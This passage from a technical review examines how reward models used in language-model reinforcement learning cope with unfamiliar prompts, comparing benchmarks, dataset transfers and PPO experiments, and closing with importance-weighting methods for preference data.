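| Wrong problem and solution | 24.0% |

The reward model added 10.4 points when it saw the correct problem, 7.4 when it saw no problem, and none when it saw the wrong one. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a text is coherent rather than whether it solves the problem. But the last row shows that the problem strongly influences the reward model when it contradicts the solution. Deleting the problem probably does little harm because a worked solution tends to repeat its key numbers.

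Preference-trained reward models are also good at detecting when a response doesn't match its prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored each response under its own prompt and under four random prompts from the same dataset. For five public reward models of about 8 billion parameters, the response's own prompt gave the highest score 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This shows only that the models can detect off-topic responses. In most preference pairs both responses are on topic, and a penalty that lowers both scores equally doesn't affect the comparison.

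A more telling test keeps the responses fixed and changes the prompt so that a different response becomes the right one. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a benchmark of 1,097 such cases covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each case, language models wrote four responses to one request, varying the formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each suited to one of the responses. In a case about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition matches the terse, formal response, and a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers matches the long, casual one.

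A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way for every prompt. It would pick the right response for one prompt in four and order half of the pairs correctly. The best of the 24 models tested, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model prompted to rank all four responses, picked the right one 49.27% of the time. The best conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, picked the right one 49.16% of the time and ordered 69.97% of pairs correctly. (The *Rufus-Air* developers used this model in their RL stage.) Both models clearly use the prompt, but about half the time they still rank a response written for a different prompt first.

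Rewording a prompt can also change how a reward model ranks the responses. Zhou and Li wrote two paraphrases of each prompt and counted how often a model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three versions. The Skywork model did so 58% of the time and the large Qwen3 model 16%.

RMGAP has no familiar prompts for comparison, so the 49% figure doesn't show how much accuracy reward models lose on unfamiliar ones. The labels are also synthetic, based on a language model's judgement of which prompt suits which response. Other models checked every case, but people checked only a fifth of them, so some of the apparent errors may be faults in the benchmark. The Skywork model scored lowest on reasoning, at 42%, but this is little evidence of how well it judges mathematics, because the responses in that category differ in style rather than correctness.

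RMGAP makes the 2-point loss in the translation test look less reassuring. Translation kept the meaning of each prompt, and the better summary was often recognisable without the prompt. A developer shouldn't expect so small a loss on RL prompts where the right answer depends on the request, such as a proof with a particular starting assumption.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

The move from Reddit posts to news articles, which Lin and colleagues tested with the same labellers throughout, is a more natural change of prompts. Their main interest was in whether a separate reward model copes better than the one implied by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains no separate reward model. It adjusts the policy itself to make chosen responses more probable, relative to the reference model, than rejected ones. Rearranging the formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives the reward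 for which a DPO policy would be optimal:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so anyone with the policy and its reference model can use this implicit reward to rank them. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model both ways on the Reddit comparisons. The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, and also when the prompts stayed the same but a newer model wrote the responses.

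They then repeated the comparison across whole datasets, where prompts, responses and annotators all change. They used three base models and three training sets, and tested each reward model on five other datasets. On held-out data from the training set, explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model winning 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets it won more than 90%. Averaged over the nine combinations of base model and training set, explicit models lost 10.4 points of accuracy on the other datasets and implicit ones lost 13.2. The explicit model was also more accurate on RMGAP, where the Tülu 3 project's 8-billion-parameter reward model ordered 62.7% of pairs correctly and its DPO model of the same size ordered 55.4%.

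An implicit reward model has to assign sensible probabilities to every word of a response, and this may be harder to carry over to new prompts than a single judgement of quality. The models were equally accurate on familiar data, so that accuracy did not show which would generalise better.

### Transfer between preference datasets

A fall from one dataset to another is ambiguous because the second dataset may simply be harder. The Gemma results contain a good example. An explicit model trained on UltraFeedback scored 77.7% there and 74.4% on Chatbot Arena votes, an apparent loss of 3.3 points. A model trained on the Arena votes themselves scored only 74.1%. By that standard the UltraFeedback model had lost nothing. (The Arena training set was much smaller, so this is a low standard.)

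Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, provide the better baseline for every dataset in their study because they train a model on each one. Three datasets concern helpfulness and three concern harmlessness, and they test each model on the other two datasets in its group. The table shows four of the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the original labels. The last column is the shortfall against a model trained on the test dataset.

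| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy at home | Accuracy on test set | Fall from home | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 79.3% | 61.0% | 18.4 | 11.7 |
| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 72.6% | 67.8% | 4.9 | 11.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless | 89.3% | 64.9% | 24.4 | 7.7 |
| RAIL | PKU-SafeRLHF | 91.1% | 96.5% | −5.4 | −7.2 |

The first two rows have almost the same shortfall, although one model's accuracy fell by 18 points and the other's by 5. Anthropic Helpful is hard even for a model trained on it, which makes the first fall look larger and the second much smaller. In the last row, the model trained on a different dataset was more accurate than the one trained on the test dataset.

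The average shortfall in accuracy is 5.2 points across both model families and all 24 transfers. Calculated from the reported accuracies, it is 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 points for harmlessness.

The study mainly examines weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Weak labels added only 1.2 points to the average shortfall in transfer. In the worst Llama case, a model trained on weak HelpSteer3 labels scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3 and 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, not far above guessing. Le and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps the model's internal representations of responses close to those of the pretrained model. This cut the extra loss from weak labels to 0.2 points, but the other 5.2 points remained. Those points appear even with the original labels, so better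 labels on the same data would not have removed them.

The accuracy loss was larger when the reward model had to choose among more responses. On UltraFeedback, with the penalty in use, a model trained on Anthropic Helpful was 6.8 points behind one trained on UltraFeedback at choosing between two responses, and 10.2 points behind at picking the best of four. RL also rewards the highest-scoring responses, so pairwise accuracy may understate the problem in RL.

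Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, responses and annotation all change together in their tests. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens (word pieces) and its preferred responses average 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People labelled those two datasets under different schemes, and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so some of the 5.2 points must come from disagreement about what counts as a good answer. The figure is better treated as a rough measure of what happens when a team borrows another team's reward model than as an estimate of the harm from unfamiliar prompts alone.

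### Searching for cases where two models disagree

Labelled datasets cover only the prompts that somebody chose to label. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead start from unlabelled prompts and collect judgements only where two reward models disagree. They drew 1,000 prompts from a pool built from six benchmarks, covering school mathematics, programming, general knowledge and open-ended requests. A language model had rewritten the prompts in the pool so that the reward models were less likely to have seen them in training. For each prompt, five models picked at random from 20 wrote responses.

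Ten reward models scored the responses, and each model's scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For two reward models A and B, with rescaled scores s_A and s_B, the discrepancy on a pair of responses is

| [ s_A(x, y₁) − s_A(x, y₂) ] − [ s_B(x, y₁) − s_B(x, y₂) ] |

Score offsets that depend only on the prompt cancel here, so the search finds real disagreements about the responses. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better in 450 cases, made up of the ten largest discrepancies for each of the 45 pairs of models. The reward models' agreement with Claude ranged from 91.6% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B to 24.9% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, where the lowest-ranked model here had done much better.

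The agreement rates rank the reward models on their most extreme disagreements. Each case counts for one model and against another, so the rates have to average about 50%, and they do (49.9%). A rate of 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that a model is wrong on three quarters of new prompts. The rates also don't show whether reward models in general lose 2 points of accuracy or 20 on new prompts.

Even the ranking needs some caution. It puts Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B below the older DeBERTa model from the translation test. On RMGAP, that Skywork model orders more pairs correctly than two models ranked well above it here. The rescaling may be partly responsible. One extreme score can shrink all of a model's other gaps, so that its opponent's gaps dominate the search. The model is then tested mainly on the cases where its opponent is most confident, and probably most often right. Luo and colleagues'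 method is still useful for finding suspicious prompts with few resources, even if its ranking isn't useful.

### Other languages

Recent multilingual tests usually change the language of prompts and responses together, as would happen if developers added Spanish requests to the RL prompts. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) measured the accuracy of an implicit reward model trained in English and found 71% in English, 69% in French, 67% in German, 62% in Russian and 61% in Spanish. LeVine and colleagues found a loss within the same 2 to 10 point range, 7.9 points, when they translated both prompts and responses. Similarity to English evidently doesn't fully explain the losses, since accuracy was lower in Spanish than in Russian.

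The same work found that translating responses before scoring them made the scores unreliable, probably because the translation distorted the text. LeVine and colleagues also used machine translation, so part of their 6.6-point loss on translated responses may come from distorted summaries rather than the change of language.

M-RewardBench reduces this problem by using professional translations, in 22 languages, of RewardBench, an English benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. *mR3* (2025) concluded from earlier results, including those on M-RewardBench, that reward models still did worse outside English. *CroCo* (2026) reports that newer models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, outperform the benchmark's original baselines. Accuracy on the benchmark has therefore risen, but that alone doesn't show that the gap with English has closed. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) uses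 the same translations to study how scores shift between languages, which need not affect accuracy.

### Large losses behind a good average

Most of these results are averages over many kinds of prompt, and accuracy can vary widely between them. *DualEval* (2026) compared a public reward model with human votes on 891 pairs of responses. The model agreed with people on 62% of pairs overall, but the rate was 71% for mathematics and only 57% for coding.

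Accuracy on one kind of prompt can even fall below chance. Lin and colleagues also tested their 2-billion-parameter reward models on RewardBench. The explicit model trained on Chatbot Arena votes was right on 90% of the easy chat pairs but only 38% of the safety pairs. A policy trained against it on safety prompts would more often be rewarded for the worse response than for the better one. The model trained on HH-RLHF, which includes comparisons about harmlessness, scored 74% on the same safety pairs. Some of the difference may come from the Arena voters' preferences rather than from missing prompts.

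Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of ordinary pairs but only 50%, the same as chance, on a rare kind of prompt that makes up 2% of the test. Its overall accuracy is 79.4%. A test of 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is too large to detect the 0.6-point drop. But if half of the RL prompts are of that kind, the model's accuracy on the RL prompts is 65%.

Breaking the same test down by kind of prompt would not help much, because it contains only about 20 pairs of the rare kind, enough to estimate accuracy to within 22 percentage points. Estimating it to within 5 points takes about 385 pairs, and a random sample would need about 19,000 labeled pairs to include that many. Developers who already suspect a problem with a particular kind of prompt can label 385 pairs of that kind directly.

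## What the mismatch does to the trained policy

To measure how a mismatch affects the policy, researchers have to train the same starting policy several times, changing the reward model or the RL prompts between runs. Few have done so, partly because the runs take so much compute. One run with a 13-billion-parameter policy took Ivison and colleagues about three days on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

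### Three sets of prompts for one mathematics test

Their study was the first systematic test. They used Tülu 2 13B as the starting policy and trained four reward models to score its answers, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. They trained one of each size only on UltraFeedback, a set of 60,908 comparisons, and the other on a mixture of about 260,000 comparisons. The mixture combined UltraFeedback with HH-RLHF, questions from StackExchange, and 6,949 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions, among other data.

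They then ran PPO with each reward model on three sets of 20,000 prompts: a random sample of UltraFeedback, a set from the GSM8K training questions, and a set of mathematical prompts that a language model picked from UltraFeedback and two collections of real chatbot conversations. The starting policy scored 46% on the GSM8K test questions.

With either 70B reward model, training on the GSM8K training questions raised the GSM8K score significantly, and the best policy reached 62%. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, training on either set of mathematics prompts gave worse results than training on UltraFeedback prompts. Results were also poor when the 13B mixture model or the 70B UltraFeedback model was used with the mathematics prompts drawn from conversations. Ivison and colleagues suggest that weaker reward models may generalise poorly to prompts they were not trained on.

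This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit all of the results. The GSM8K questions were probably no more familiar to the 70B UltraFeedback model than the selected prompts, some of which came from UltraFeedback itself. Yet the model worked well with the GSM8K questions and poorly with the selected prompts. That difference is more likely due to the GSM8K training questions closely resembling the test.

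The 13B UltraFeedback model could also judge unfamiliar mathematics quite well. Using it to pick the best of 16 answers from the starting policy, without any RL, raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 60.5%. So its scores were useful on these questions as long as the starting policy wrote the answers. The problem seems to begin when RL changes the answers or uses the size of the score gaps as well as the ranking.

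Different KL penalties also complicate the comparison between small and large reward models. Ivison and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 with the 13B models and 0.0325 with the 70B models, because a weaker penalty was workable with the larger ones. The policies trained with the 70B models were therefore freer to change. All of these runs were also short. At 64 prompts per update, 20,000 prompts gave about 310 updates, and the team found that training needed about 900 to converge.

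### Adding mathematics and code to a general mix

Most developers want a policy that is good at many things, so Ivison and colleagues also tried a broader set of RL prompts. They added 20,000 mathematics prompts and 20,000 coding prompts to UltraFeedback, then sampled 60,908 prompts from the combined set. About 40% of the sampled prompts were from the added mathematics and coding prompts. The table compares policies trained on UltraFeedback prompts (left of each arrow) with policies trained on the broader set (right).

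| Reward model | GSM8K | Coding | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 → 54.5 | 47.7 → 47.8 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 51.0 → 50.5 | 46.8 → 43.8 | 61.6 → 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 → 56.5 | 47.3 → 48.4 | 62.8 → 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5 → 52.0 | 46.1 → 44.9 | 61.8 → 61.1 |

The average fell slightly in all four cases, and neither mathematics nor coding improved consistently. Poor coverage doesn't obviously explain this, because the two policies that got worse at coding were trained with the mixture reward models. Those models had seen labelled mathematics and StackExchange answers, so they should have handled the new prompts best. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already diverse enough, and that the new mix left less training for other tasks. They also suspect that the StackExchange labels are noisy. If so, those labels may not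 have helped the reward models, even though they covered the right prompts.

The result was much worse in one run, where Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with a policy based on Llama 3 8B and the 70B UltraFeedback reward model. The policy's average score rose from 61.3 before RL to 65.8 with UltraFeedback prompts, but fell to 58.9 with the new mix. Its reasoning score was 60.8 with UltraFeedback prompts and 40.6 with the new mix. Coding and truthfulness were also lower with the new mix, by 6.8 and 10.4 points.

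Prompt shift alone does not explain this fall, because the same reward model and the same two sets of prompts made a difference of only 0.4 points for the Llama 2 policy. Something about the newer policy must have mattered too. The training settings had been tuned on the older model and may have been unstable on the newer one. Part of the fall could also be an artefact of marking, since the GSM8K test takes the last number in a response as the answer, and a policy that starts adding remarks after its answer would lose marks. With only one reported result for each setting, it is hard to choose between these explanations.

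### Seventeen reward models, one policy

The *RewardBench 2* experiments kept the RL prompts fixed and varied the reward model. The starting policy was Tülu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on example answers, and the prompts came from the Tülu 3 preference data. The developers ran PPO with 17 reward models and averaged the scores on nine benchmarks. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO, and a DPO model trained on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

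The table groups the 17 runs. "Best of 16" is the average score, on a slightly different set of benchmarks, when the reward model picks one of 16 answers from the same starting policy.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (nine models) | Tülu, or Tülu and Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 | Skywork, one pass | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
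| Tülu 3 | Skywork, two passes | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 (three models) | Tülu, with labels deliberately flipped | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

Policies trained with the nine well-matched reward models all did about as well as DPO, although the reward models' benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data produced, on average, about 60% as much improvement in the policy as the matched models.

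The gap looks smaller when the reward models are trained with the same settings. Two of the matched models used only Tülu data, with the same learning rate and number of passes as the first Skywork model. Their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, which is 1.0 and 1.8 points above the Skywork policy's 58.5. The two Tülu policies differ by 0.8 points even though their reward models have the same listed settings, so some of the gap may be chance. The policy for a reward model trained with these settings on both datasets scored 60.4, so adding labels on the RL prompts was enough to close the gap.

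The developers attribute the drop to a mismatch between the two sets of prompts. But the Skywork data differ from the Tülu data in other ways too:

- The Tülu data include answers written by the starting policy itself, so using Skywork alone also adds response shift.
- GPT-4o labelled the Tülu pairs, while Skywork selected its pairs from existing preference datasets.
- Skywork has about 80,000 pairs and Tülu about 270,000. Cutting down either dataset lowered reward models' benchmark scores.

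Changing the reward model's starting model had a larger effect. The reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct and trained on Tülu data had the same preference data, RL prompts and training settings as the two closest Tülu models, but its policy scored 3.1 to 3.9 points lower. This effect involves no prompt shift. It is surprising because Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in later training. The gap remained when the developers used a weaker KL penalty.

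It isn't clear why this lineage matters. The developers found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on. That alone wouldn't do harm, because PPO compares a policy's answers only with one another. It would matter if the reward model also favoured whichever of the policy's answers resembled Llama's. The effect isn't universal either. In the Llama 3 runs by Ivison and colleagues, a reward model built on Llama 2 trained the policy well on UltraFeedback prompts.

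### Separating unfamiliar prompts from unfamiliar responses

Response shift alone can remove the benefit of a reward model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained three reward models, each on answers from a different language model, one of which was the policy's own model. All three improved on held-out data similar to their training data. The two trained on other models' answers did not improve performance on the downstream task, even though one set of answers came from a model stronger than the policy. The Skywork result could have the same cause.

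*It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) changed the RL prompts while keeping the reward model and starting policy fixed. The reward model, trained on StackExchange preferences, could tell good answers from bad ones on the RL prompts when the answers came from the dataset. But when two versions of the policy answered 1,000 of these prompts, people disagreed with the reward model's choice between the two answers about 40% of the time. Removing the prompts that produced these disagreements significantly improved the policy, despite leaving less data.

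The problem in their result was the combination of prompt and response, since the reward model handled the same prompts well with other answers. The 40% figure also needs a baseline, because people often disagree with one another. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates between people of 63% to 67% for summaries, so they disagree 33% to 37% of the time. If StackExchange answers are similar, only a small part of the 40% is due to the reward model.

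Changing the RL prompts also changes what the policy practises. This affects Ivison and colleagues' experiments more than those in *RewardBench 2*, where every policy practised on the same prompts. A policy that trains on GSM8K questions may improve at GSM8K partly because it writes thousands of solutions in the right format. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that even random rewards can help on a narrow set of prompts. If the policy already answers most of them correctly, rewarding answers at random can make its usual answer even more likely. An improvement in mathematics after training on mathematics prompts is therefore weak evidence that the reward model scored the answers accurately.

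### Why success at best-of-N does not carry over

Across 113 reward models, *RewardBench 2* scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. But among the 14 models trained on unflipped labels and used in PPO, the correlation between best-of-16 and PPO results, calculated from the reported scores, is about −0.5. Much of this negative correlation comes from the three Llama-based models, which had the best best-of-16 results and the worst PPO results.

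One reason is that best-of-16 does not use the RL prompts. The reward model scores answers to the test questions directly, so how well it scores answers to the RL prompts does not affect the result.

Best-of-16 also changes the responses much less than PPO does. Picking one answer from 16 can make a given answer at most 16 times as likely as before. PPO repeats its updates hundreds of times, and can turn an answer that the starting policy almost never gave into the trained policy's usual answer. In the error bound, C_pol is at most 4 for best-of-16 but has no fixed limit for PPO. A reward model can rank the starting policy's answers very well and still make large mistakes on the answers that the policy learns to give during RL.

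The 113 reward models ranged from very poor to very good, which also makes a high correlation easier to get. PPO results level off once a well-matched reward model is reasonably good. The matched model with the lowest best-of-16 score (48.0) led to a PPO score of 60.2, and the one with the highest (53.8) led to 60.4.

The ranking of reward models can also depend on when researchers test the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies against language models that reasoned in writing before judging answers. With a specially trained judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. With an off-the-shelf judge, the rating peaked lower but was 542 at that step. *RewardBench 2* reports the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any later decline. If poorly matched reward models cause earlier declines, its figures understate the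 damage from the mismatch.

### The spread of scores within a prompt

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, but RL also depends on the gaps between their scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these gaps by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to one prompt:

Var_{y∼π(·|x)}[ r(x, y) ] = ½ · E_{y, y′∼π(·|x)}[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )² ]

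An offset that depends only on the prompt cancels here, as it does in the optimum. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward, true or learned, by a fixed amount is at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over the RL prompts. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write.

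Suppose a policy answers a question correctly half the time, and two reward models always score the correct answer higher, one by 0.2 and the other by 0.02. Both are 100% accurate. The first update to the policy is ten times smaller with the second model. With β = 0.05, the KL-regularised optimal policy is correct 98% of the time with the first model and 60% with the second.

Razin and colleagues tested this with UltraFeedback, using 80% of the prompts to train reward models and the rest for RL. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, served as the true reward and supplied all the labels. The starting policy was Pythia-2.8B. The reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from this policy rather than from the original dataset. For comparison, the team also trained policies directly on the true reward, and on a version of it with the same ranking but smaller gaps between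 scores.

| Reward used in RL | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on 50% policy answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Model trained on 0% policy answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

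After one pass through the RL prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Early in training, using an imperfect reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

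These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which is the true reward with the gaps between its scores deliberately compressed, so the negative figures for accuracy don't establish a general rule. High variance alone isn't enough. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate, and training on it produced the largest rise in the model's own scores without a matching rise in the true reward.

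Unfamiliar prompts may therefore do harm without changing any rankings. In the translation test by LeVine and colleagues, translating prompts brought scores closer together much more than it reduced accuracy. If the same happens when developers add mathematics to the RL prompts, the policy will learn mathematics slowly and chat at the usual speed. Rescaling all the scores by one constant won't fix this, because the gaps on mathematics will still be smaller than those on chat. Some RL algorithms divide each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, which strengthens a weak signal but also strengthens the errors on that prompt just as much.

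Reward variance might also explain the lineage effect. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so the best reward model depends on the policy. Perhaps the Llama-based models gave Tülu's answers scores that were too close together. This is only a guess, because the *RewardBench 2* results do not include reward variances for the PPO runs.

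### Training that works despite a mismatch

A large change of prompts doesn't always spoil RL. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues trained reward models on ratings of summaries in six languages, then used each one in PPO to train summarisers in other languages. People compared the results with the summariser before RL. These are the shares of comparisons that the trained summariser won:

| Language of the reward model | English summaries | Spanish summaries |
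|---|---|---|
| English | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| Spanish | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| German | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| Russian | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Turkish | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| Vietnamese | 66.2% | 64.7% |

Every reward model improved the policy in both languages. Several did better than the one trained in the policy's own language, but the ranking is uncertain because 250 comparisons per entry leave a margin of error of about 6 points. The team suggests that a reward model's quirks are harder to exploit in another language. A model that overrates certain Vietnamese words, for example, can't lead an English summariser to repeat them. Accuracy in the target language was again a poor guide to results, with a Kendall correlation of only 0.1 between the two rankings of reward models.

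In this experiment, the prompts and responses both changed language, but the task and the standard for a good summary stayed the same, which is a much easier case than moving from chat to mathematics. In *PaTaRM* (2025), RL similarly improved the policy at following instructions, although the reward model had not trained on that kind of task. However, the reward model received written criteria for judging each answer, so it did not have to infer the standard from its training data. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, by contrast, the instability seen with unfamiliar prompts could end in training collapse.

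### An experiment that would isolate prompt shift

To isolate prompt shift, researchers would have to change only the labelling prompts. The RL prompts, the source of the responses, the standard of quality, the number of labels and the base model would all have to stay the same. Razin and colleagues' experiment comes close to this design, but it varies the responses and keeps the prompts the same.

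Summaries of Reddit posts and news articles would make a good first test, since the same standard of quality can apply to both. The starting policy would write two summaries of every text, and one simulated annotator would label all the pairs. Researchers would then train several reward models on equal numbers of pairs, varying the share of pairs that come from news articles. Finally, they would run RL with each reward model on the same new set of news articles and score the policies with the simulated annotator.

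If the RL prompts are all news articles and a share s of the labelling prompts are, then C_prompt = 1/√s:

| News articles among the labelling prompts | C_prompt |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 25% | 2 |
| 4% | 5 |
| None | infinite |

If prompt shift matters, the policies should get worse from the top of this table to the bottom. The first few rows would be the most useful to developers because they would show how quickly a small number of relevant labels restores performance.

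Two control runs would help interpret the results. One would train on the annotator's true scores to show how much the policy can gain from these prompts with this RL method. The other would train on random scores to show how much of that gain comes from training itself, regardless of the scores.

Response shift would still occur during RL, because each reward model pushes the policy in a different direction. The researchers could control for this by repeating the runs and regularly retraining each reward model on the current policy's summaries of that reward model's labelling prompts. This would keep the reward model's training responses similar to the policy's current ones without adding any news articles. If the differences between policies disappeared, the harm would have come from prompt shift and response shift together, not from prompt shift alone.

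The researchers should also measure reward accuracy and variance on the news articles throughout training, to distinguish wrong rewards from weak ones. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy tests can predict policy quality better when they use more responses per prompt, so a few summaries per article would be better than two. Reporting the whole training curve, with the KL divergence at each point, would prevent a slow run from being mistaken for a harmful one.

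The nine matched policies in *RewardBench 2* had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. With similar variation, such an experiment would usually need only three runs per reward model to detect a one-point difference, though five would be safer. A second version could use mathematics prompts for RL and replace the news articles in the labelling data with mathematics. A program could then check the final answers, so the experiment wouldn't rely on a simulated annotator that might be poor at mathematics.

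## Reweighting preference data toward the RL prompts

If preference data contain a lot of chat and a little mathematics, developers can give the mathematics more weight when they train the reward model. The standard technique, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each preference pair by the density ratio of its prompt. It requires the text of both sets of prompts but no new preference labels.

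Write w(x) for the density ratio ρ(x)/ρ_label(x), and loss(x) for the average Bradley-Terry loss on pairs with prompt x. Then

E_{x∼ρ}[ loss(x) ] = E_{x∼ρ_label}[ w(x) · loss(x) ]

The left-hand side is the loss on the RL prompts, which developers can't measure because those prompts have no labels. The right-hand side is an average over labelled pairs. Minimising this average trains the reward model for the RL prompts, provided the same models write the responses to both sets of prompts and the same standard of quality applies to both.

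### The procedure

1. Collect the labelling prompts and a large sample of the RL prompts.
2. Use a fixed language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. Estimate the density ratio from the embeddings.
4. Multiply the loss on each preference pair by the ratio for its prompt.
5. Retrain the reward model from its original starting point.
6. Label a few hundred pairs of responses to RL prompts, and compare the weighted reward model with an unweighted one on those pairs.

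The labels in the last step are worth collecting because the weights are only estimates. Held-out labelling prompts can't reveal a bad estimate, because using them to predict the loss on the RL prompts requires the same weights.

Developers can draw pairs in proportion to their weights instead of weighting the loss. This prevents one pair with a huge weight from dominating a batch, but it repeats rare pairs many times. If 50 mathematics pairs have to make up half of 10,000 draws, each one appears about 100 times, and the reward model may memorise it.

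### Estimating the density ratio

A classifier can estimate the ratio of ρ to ρ_label directly. In *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use this method to compare human-written responses with a model's own, and it works the same way for prompts. They warn that estimating the two distributions separately and dividing hardly works for language, because the errors in the two estimates accumulate.

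The developers pool n_label labelling prompts with n_RL RL prompts and train a classifier to predict which set each prompt came from. Let p be the predicted probability that a prompt is an RL prompt. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = (n_label / n_RL) × p / (1 − p)

The first factor corrects for the difference in size between the two sets. Suppose there are 10,000 labelling prompts, 5% of them mathematics, and 50,000 RL prompts, half of them mathematics. The pool then contains 500 mathematics prompts from the labelling set and 25,000 from the RL set, so p is 0.980 for mathematics. The ratio p/(1 − p) is 50, and multiplying it by 10,000/50,000 gives the correct weight of 10.

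A classifier is easy to train, but the weights depend on its probabilities being accurate near 1, where they are hardest to get right. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the weight by about ten. The classifier also shouldn't be trained on the prompts it will weight, because it may memorise that they are labelling prompts and make their weights too low. Developers can avoid this by splitting the labelling prompts into several parts and computing the weights for each part with a classifier trained on the others.

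Kernel mean matching uses no classifier. It chooses the weights directly, so that the weighted labelling prompts have the same average features as the RL prompts:

minimise ‖ (1/n_label) Σ w_i φ(x_i) − (1/n_RL) Σ φ(x′_j) ‖², with 0 ≤ w_i ≤ B and an average weight close to 1

Here x_i are labelling prompts, x′_j are RL prompts, B is a cap on the weights, and φ is a very long list of features that a similarity function, or kernel, defines implicitly. The main weakness is that the method produces a list of weights rather than a function of the prompt, so developers can't compute a weight for a held-out prompt and have no simple way to test the fit or choose the kernel. The method also needs the similarity of every pair of labelling prompts, which for 100,000 prompts is ten billion numbers, or about 40 gigabytes.

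KLIEP, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, fits a function w(x) by

maximising (1/n_RL) Σ log w(x′_j), with (1/n_label) Σ w(x_i) = 1

This makes the reweighted labelling distribution as close as possible to the RL distribution in KL divergence. Its weakness is that a few RL prompts unlike anything in the preference data can have a large effect on the fit, because the logarithm falls without limit as w approaches zero.

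Least-squares fitting minimises the squared error of the ratio over the labelling prompts. The true ratio is unknown, but it drops out when the square is multiplied out, leaving

minimise (1/(2 n_label)) Σ w(x_i)² − (1/n_RL) Σ w(x′_j)

If w is a weighted sum of fixed features, developers can fit it by solving one system of linear equations, which makes this the fastest method. But it can produce negative weights, which developers have to set to zero. Squared error also makes the fit depend mostly on the largest ratios, so the estimates for common prompts can be poor.

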